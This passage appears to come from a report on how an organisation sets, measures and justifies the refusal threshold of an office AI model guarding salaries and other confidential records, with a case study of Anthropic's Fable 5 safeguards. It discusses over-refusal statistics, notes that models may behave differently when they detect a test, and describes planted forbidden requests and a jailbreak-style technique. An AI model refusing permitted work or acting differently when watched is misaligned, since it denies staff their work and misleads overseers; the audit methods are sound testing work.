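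Suppose 500 of the assistant's daily answers concern pay or scored just below the threshold, and these contain 80% of the leaks. Over 20 working days, the firm reviews 1,000 of the 10,000 risky answers and 1,000 of the roughly 186,000 others. Each leak found in the risky group represents 10 leaks, and each one found elsewhere represents about 186. On average, the firm finds 0.8 leaks this way, compared with 0.1 if it reviewed 2,000 answers chosen at random. It still needs to review some ordinary answers, because it would never find the leaks that the score misses if it reviewed only high-scoring answers.

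*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) describes a similar problem at companies that let automated tests decide which product changes to release. Once they do, nobody measures the effects of the approved changes, so the tests can lose their value without anyone noticing. The paper proposes sending a random share of those decisions to a full experiment.

Even the stratified audit takes a reviewer about a month and usually finds one leak or none. It would expose a serious failure, such as a whole folder open to everyone, but it can't show whether the leak rate is 5% or 10%. A judge model could read every answer instead. With a 5% false-flag rate, it would flag about 490 clean answers a day, which is too many to check, but at 0.1% it would flag about 10. For this reason, Dobi and colleagues tune their judge mainly to avoid false flags. They also send a random part of each day's sample to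 human reviewers and retest the judge on fresh examples with known labels, because an update to the judge can look like a change in what it measures.

User reports are a poor substitute for testing. At Pinterest, they correlated only weakly with the measured rate, partly because some people don't report content they were looking for.

### Planted requests

The firm can measure leaks much more efficiently by planting forbidden requests. It could invent an employee with a distinctive salary, then have test accounts with ordinary roles ask for that salary in many different ways. A leak would harm nobody because the employee isn't real. Software can search the replies for the number, and a person can check the rest for hints. Fifteen such requests a day would make 300 in 20 working days. At the middle setting about 15 should leak, so a doubling to 30 would stand out within a month. The firm should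 also plant permitted requests, such as a payroll officer asking for the same salary, to catch a change that makes the assistant refuse both.

Planted requests test only for the kinds of leak their writers thought of, and rewording the same few questions every month again produces related cases. New planted requests should be based on leaks and near misses that the audits find. The firm also has to exclude planted requests from its traffic statistics, since 15 a day would more than double the apparent number of forbidden requests.

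A month with no leaks could also mean that the tests are too weak. Kaur recommends a positive control, which is a system known to have the fault. Here it could be a copy of the assistant that has no confidentiality rules and can access only invented records. If the planted requests get the salary out of that copy only half the time, 300 of them provide about as much evidence as 150 that always work. The result may still be too reassuring, because models sometimes behave differently when they detect a test. Planted requests should therefore look like ordinary ones, with the same accounts, typing errors and half-finished explanations that staff use.

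## How should an organisation choose, justify and revise its setting?

After measuring its assistant's error rates, an organisation has to choose a setting that it can defend to staff, a regulator or a court. European data-protection law, American trade-secret and health-privacy law, and the main American framework for AI risk all leave the choice of setting to the organisation, so it needs a sensible procedure and a written record of its reasons.

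### Seven steps

1. Sort the material into classes by how much harm a leak would do and who may have it. If the assistant also writes to outsiders, they need a class of their own. Three or four classes are usually enough, because each needs its own test of about 300 forbidden requests.
2. Remove what the assistant doesn't need to see. Merger papers, passwords and open disciplinary cases go behind access controls, and someone corrects permissions that are too wide.
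3. For each class, estimate how many forbidden requests still get through and how many over-refusals one leak is worth. Both estimates should be ranges.
4. Measure both error rates at every available setting, using requests that played no part in tuning.
5. Choose one setting per class, normally the one with the lowest expected cost across most of the range. If a contract or regulator limits one of the errors, apply that limit first.
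6. Try the settings on a small group of users.
7. Decide which events will trigger a review, and set a date for one in case none of them happens.

Suppose the firm in the running example has corrected its permissions, so that one forbidden request a day gets through instead of ten. On average, 0.8 requests a day concern pay and 0.2 concern something else, the same proportions as before. If the three settings have the same error rates in both classes, the best setting depends on the cost ratio as follows.

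| One leak is worth this many over-refusals | Never refuse | Lenient | Middle | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pay** | Below 1.5 | 1.5 to 74 | 74 to 1,230 | 1,230 to 55,000 |
| **Everything else** | Below 120 | 120 to 5,700 | 5,700 to 95,000 | 95,000 to 4.3 million |

If the firm puts the cost ratio between 200 and 1,000, the middle setting is best for pay and the lenient one is best for everything else, so the firm doesn't need to narrow the estimate further.

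The trial in step 6 will reveal much more about over-refusals than about leaks. If 200 of the 2,000 employees use the assistant for 20 working days, they will make about 20,000 requests. The firm can expect about 58 wrong refusals but only two forbidden requests, so a trial without leaks proves almost nothing about the leak rate. The firm has to measure leaks with planted requests instead. The trial is also a good time to ask refused users what they did next, because some may have taken the work to another tool.

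A review trigger is also a threshold, and it can give false alarms. The middle setting should leak on about 15 of a month's 300 planted requests about pay. If the organisation reviews the setting whenever it counts 25 or more leaks in a month, chance alone will lead to a review in about 1 month out of 100. If the leak rate doubles, the trigger will detect it within a month about 85% of the time. False alarms would be more common if the planted requests resembled each other.

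A new model, a new system prompt or a new source of data should also lead to a review. A single real leak doesn't require one unless it reveals a new kind of failure, because the firm already expects some leaks. Requests for exemptions should go through the same procedure as the original choice. Resistance from the business has led many firms to soften their data-loss-prevention rules, and an assistant will probably meet the same resistance.

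### Who should decide?

Security staff, users and the people in the records would each be likely, if they set the threshold alone, to give too little weight to errors that fall on the others. Security staff tend to get the blame for leaks, but they don't have to run a payroll with an assistant that keeps refusing. Users do have to work with those refusals, and they are less likely to be blamed for leaks. The people in the records are harmed by leaks and may never learn of them.

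The decision should belong to a senior manager who is responsible for both the firm's security and its daily work. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), part of a voluntary framework from the US standards agency, makes executives responsible for decisions about AI risks. ICO's *Data protection by design*, an audit toolkit from Britain's data-protection regulator, says trade-off decisions should be "signed off at an appropriately senior level". Inside Privacy reports that the regulator also recommends an independent approval process. NIST also recommends involving assessors who didn't build the system, so the team that tuned the threshold shouldn't be the only one to test it.

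Each group can estimate what it knows best. Payroll staff know how much a wrong refusal disrupts their work. Most employees could be either the person asking or the person whose salary is leaked, so the firm can ask a sample of them how many colleagues they would delay by six minutes to keep their own pay from one teammate. It can't easily ask customers, so someone such as the data protection officer should represent them.

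It is better to collect these estimates separately, before a meeting where the most senior person might influence the rest. The manager has to settle a disagreement only if the estimates fall on different sides of a boundary, such as 74 or 1,230 for pay.

### What do laws and standards require?

Article 32 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), requires "a level of security appropriate to the risk". Organisations must consider the likelihood and severity of harm, as well as the state of the art and the cost of protection. Likelihood and severity correspond roughly to how often leaks happen and how much harm each one does.

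Article 32 also lists regular testing among the measures to use where appropriate. A firm that had never measured its leak rate would struggle to show that its setting suited the risk. The same list includes keeping systems available as well as confidential, so an assistant that refused everyone might not comply.

Under American law, information counts as a trade secret only if its owner has taken "reasonable measures to keep such information secret", according to the United States Code's *Definitions* (2021). The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, a model instruction for juries in federal courts in the western United States, repeats the test without giving a number for what counts as reasonable. If a formula leaked and a court found the firm's measures unreasonable, the firm could lose legal protection for the formula as well as its secrecy. A leak may therefore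 do much more harm when it exposes a trade secret than when it exposes another document, which is a good reason to put trade secrets behind a barrier.

The American health-privacy law, HIPAA, comes closest to describing a procedure. It requires "reasonable efforts to limit protected health information to the minimum necessary" (Bricker Graydon, *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*). The US health department's guidance, *Minimum Necessary Requirement*, explains that organisations must identify which classes of staff need which types of information, and under what conditions. Routine disclosures can follow a standard protocol, while unusual ones need individual review. An assistant could do the same by answering a payroll officer's ordinary questions and sending unusual ones to a person.

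HIPAA's minimum-necessary rule doesn't apply when a healthcare provider requests information for treatment, where a wrong refusal could harm the patient. In some other cases, an organisation may reasonably rely on the requester's statement that the information is the minimum needed. This is a precedent for letting a payroll officer give a reason and get an answer, although HIPAA covers only health information.

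NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance" and that organisations should define a reasonable tolerance where no guideline exists. It adds that trying to eliminate risk can be counterproductive. The *AI RMF Core* says organisations should document their tolerance, the consequences of errors and any risks they can't measure. It also says they should decide how often to review the system and give users a way to appeal.

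NIST is revising the framework. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) describes changes that would remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. These changes would not affect how much risk to accept.

### How have developers justified their settings?

No firm appears to have published both the leak rate and the over-refusal rate for an assistant that guards its own confidential records. OpenAI leaves it to users of Privacy Filter to tune the default setting, and Goehausen and Sousa's 1% cap for GATE AI limits only false positives.

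Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published much more about the classifiers that stop its models from helping with weapons or cyberattacks. These classifiers mainly assess the content of a conversation, whereas a confidentiality check also depends on who is asking, so their error rates don't transfer to an office. It is still useful to compare those rates with the reasons Anthropic has given for them.

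#### From 0.38% to 0.05%

In automated tests, Anthropic's first "constitutional classifiers" cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic also reported no statistically significant rise in refusals on real traffic, but a rise can fail to reach significance simply because the sample is small, so this result doesn't show that the refusal rate was acceptable. The United Nations University gives the first version's false-positive rate as 0.38%, which in the running example would mean 38 wrong refusals a day, nearly twice as many as at the lenient setting. Anthropic later acknowledged that the first version had made Claude somewhat more likely to refuse harmless questions.

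*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic, or about five requests a day in the running example. The improvement came from better detection. A probe that needs little compute uses the model's internal activity to flag about 5.5% of exchanges, and a stronger classifier then examines only those.

Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the new system, and no attack got detailed answers to all eight target questions. Determined attackers mostly struggled and wrong refusals are rare, which is good evidence for the setting. The test doesn't give a leak rate, however, because an attack that succeeded on seven of the eight questions would still have counted as a failure.

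#### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with much stricter safeguards. When these flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a less capable model answers instead. At launch this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic said that misuse could cause serious harm and that cautious safeguards allowed an earlier release.

Those are good reasons for a strict setting, but they would support 2% or 10% equally well. The 5% seems to be a rate Anthropic measured in its early data rather than a limit it chose. It is also a rate per session, and a session can contain many requests. If each session had five independent requests, the rate per request would be about 1%, between the lenient and middle settings.

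An average over-refusal rate also doesn't show which users the safeguards affect. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. This suggests that the safeguards stopped about two questions in five. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that even "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model, though Anthropic soon fixed that case. Similarly, an office assistant with a low average over-refusal rate could still refuse many of a payroll officer's legitimate questions.

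The weaker model makes a strict setting easier to defend, because a user who triggers the safeguards still gets an answer. On a benchmark of tasks for AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and the pass rate was 17.6% on those that went to the weaker model. The two groups of tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the assistant stayed largely useful when the weaker model took over. A firm could similarly send doubtful requests to an assistant without access to personnel files. That assistant could explain how to correct a payment, for example, but couldn't reveal a salary.

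#### Biology questions

Anthropic's case for its initial biology setting is stronger. Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions at launch because misuse could be catastrophic and a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). This reasoning compares the setting with a realistic alternative. The setting also limits the strictest treatment to the most dangerous topics, as a firm might do for merger papers.

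In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules, retrained it and reported about 85% fewer biology-related switches to the weaker model. It had checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests and those with both beneficial and harmful uses. But it published no miss rate, so readers can't tell how much of the reduction came from a more accurate classifier and how much from a more lenient setting. Anthropic's later announcement, *Made with Fable 5.1*, reports the 85% reduction only for harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine.

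#### A wider safety margin

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and calls these the "safety margin". The rule for minimising expected loss supports such a margin when failing to block a harmful request would be disastrous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the margin was much larger than in any earlier launch, but does not estimate the losses that would show how large it should be.

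Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5. Amazon researchers had found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same. It still trained a classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged harmless coding requests more often.

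If weaker models offered the same help, blocking it in Fable 5 prevented little harm. The block makes more sense as part of restoring a model that had been unavailable for nearly three weeks. A firm that tightens its assistant to satisfy a client or regulator should record that reason, so it can reconsider the setting if the demand goes away.

In September 2026, Anthropic announced about 60% fewer interventions per coding session from the cybersecurity safeguards on Fable 5.1. Part of the drop came from a decision to let the model look for software vulnerabilities, which permitted some previously forbidden requests. Anthropic still chose a wider safety margin than for Opus 5 because Fable 5.1 was more capable. A firm that changes its access policy should score the old and new settings under the same rules. Otherwise, it may think the assistant has become more accurate when the definition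 of a forbidden request has changed.

#### Safeguards that users couldn't see

Fable 5 also launched with hidden safeguards against using it to develop competing frontier models. After criticism, Anthropic made them visible and told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff". *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, quotes a longer statement in which the company explained that hidden safeguards could be narrower because users couldn't probe them, and that visible ones had to be broader, which meant more false positives.

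The low false-positive rate was a poor justification because it depended on users not knowing about the safeguards. An office assistant that omits salaries without telling users might likewise receive few complaints. The firm should measure its error rates with the notices and appeal routes that users will have already in place.

Anthropic also charges for some requests that its safeguards block before the model produces any output. It does this only for biology, distillation and frontier model development, where it reports its lowest false-positive rates. That is better than charging for every block, but if forbidden requests are rare, most of the users it charges could still be innocent.

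### A written justification for the running example

The firm compares the best combination of settings for its own assistant with the alternatives. The last two columns give the daily cost, measured in over-refusals, at each end of the firm's range for the cost ratio.

| Setting | Leaks a day | Wrong refusals a day | Cost if a leak is worth 200 | Cost if a leak is worth 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
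| **Middle for pay, lenient elsewhere** | 0.08 | 29 | **45** | **109** |
| Lenient for everything | 0.20 | 20 | 60 | 220 |
| Strict for pay, lenient elsewhere | 0.05 | 68 | 78 | 116 |
| Middle for everything | 0.05 | 200 | 210 | 250 |
| Never refuse | 1.00 | 0 | 200 | 1,000 |

The record itself could fit on one page.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Decision** | Middle setting for pay and lenient setting for everything else. Merger papers, passwords, redundancy plans and open disciplinary cases are behind access controls. |
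| **Expected errors** | 0.08 leaks a day, or about 20 a year. About 29 wrong refusals a day among 9,990 permitted requests. |
| **Cost ratio implied** | One leak is worth between 120 and 1,230 over-refusals. Our own estimate is 200 to 1,000. |
| **Evidence** | For each class, 300 forbidden test requests. The 95% interval for the leak rate is about 3% to 8% for pay and 16% to 25% elsewhere. |
| **Main uncertainty** | We assume one forbidden request a day gets past the access controls. If the true number is between 0.3 and 3, we should expect 6 to 60 leaks a year. |
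| **Alternatives rejected** | Lenient for everything allows 30 more leaks a year. Strict for pay adds 39 wrong refusals a day. Middle for everything adds 171. |
| **Appeals** | Payroll officers can enter an open case number, which the software checks. Anyone else can ask a reviewer in human resources, who replies within 30 minutes. |
| **After a leak** | We tell the person affected, correct the cause and add similar requests to the monthly test. |
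| **Decided by** | Chief operating officer, after hearing from security, payroll and employee representatives. |
| **Review** | 1 June 2027, or earlier if 25 of the month's 300 planted pay requests leak, refusals exceed 200 in a week, or the model, prompt or data sources change. |

The choice of setting depends more on how many forbidden requests are assumed to get past the access controls than on the precision of the tests. If three a day get through, the strict setting becomes better for pay at any cost ratio above about 410. If only 0.3 a day get through, never refusing becomes better for everything else at ratios below about 400. The firm should therefore spend its next month of auditing on what gets past the access controls rather than on another few hundred test questions.

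The requests that get past access controls, such as a payroll officer looking up a neighbour, may also be harder to catch than the ones in the test, so the planted requests should include some like these. If the assistant missed half of the forbidden requests that got past those controls, it would leak about 125 times a year instead of 20.

Only about 3% of the refusals would be correct, so the firm shouldn't treat a refused user as a suspect. If everyone appealed, the reviewers would have about 30 cases a day, or two and a half hours' work at 12 an hour. If they approved 4% of the forbidden requests, they would add about nine leaks a year. The case-number check would reduce their workload, but the software must confirm that the case concerns the same employee.

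### Does writing down a leak rate invite blame?

A firm's lawyers may dislike a document that predicts 20 leaks a year. After a leak, a newspaper or the other side in a lawsuit could quote the figure as proof that the firm knew what would happen and went ahead anyway.

But the middle setting leaks on 5% of forbidden requests whether or not anyone writes that down, and a firm that has never calculated its leak rate may have chosen a setting that leaks much more. Refusing every request would prevent the assistant's leaks but make it useless.

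The regulator's guidance also weakens the legal objection, at least in Britain. The ICO's *What are the accountability and governance implications of AI?* describes a "zero tolerance" approach to risks to people's rights as unrealistic and not required by law. The ICO expects organisations to identify and manage those risks. The Article 32 and trade-secret tests both depend on whether the protection was appropriate or reasonable, and a record of the alternatives considered helps a firm to argue that it was.

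The record could still hurt the firm if it showed that managers ignored a cheap improvement they knew about. For example, 20 expected leaks a year would be hard to defend if correcting the permissions on one shared folder would have prevented half of them. This is a reason to remove unnecessary access before choosing a threshold, and to record why each rejected alternative would have cost too much.

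The firm should call the leaks it forecasts "expected" rather than "acceptable", which suggests that it has given itself permission to expose someone's salary. It should also commit to reducing their number. It doesn't have to publish the threshold or the questions that get past it, since either would help people probe the assistant. Staff do need to know that the assistant sometimes leaks information and sometimes refuses questions it should answer, how to appeal a refusal, and whom to tell if they receive something they shouldn't have.
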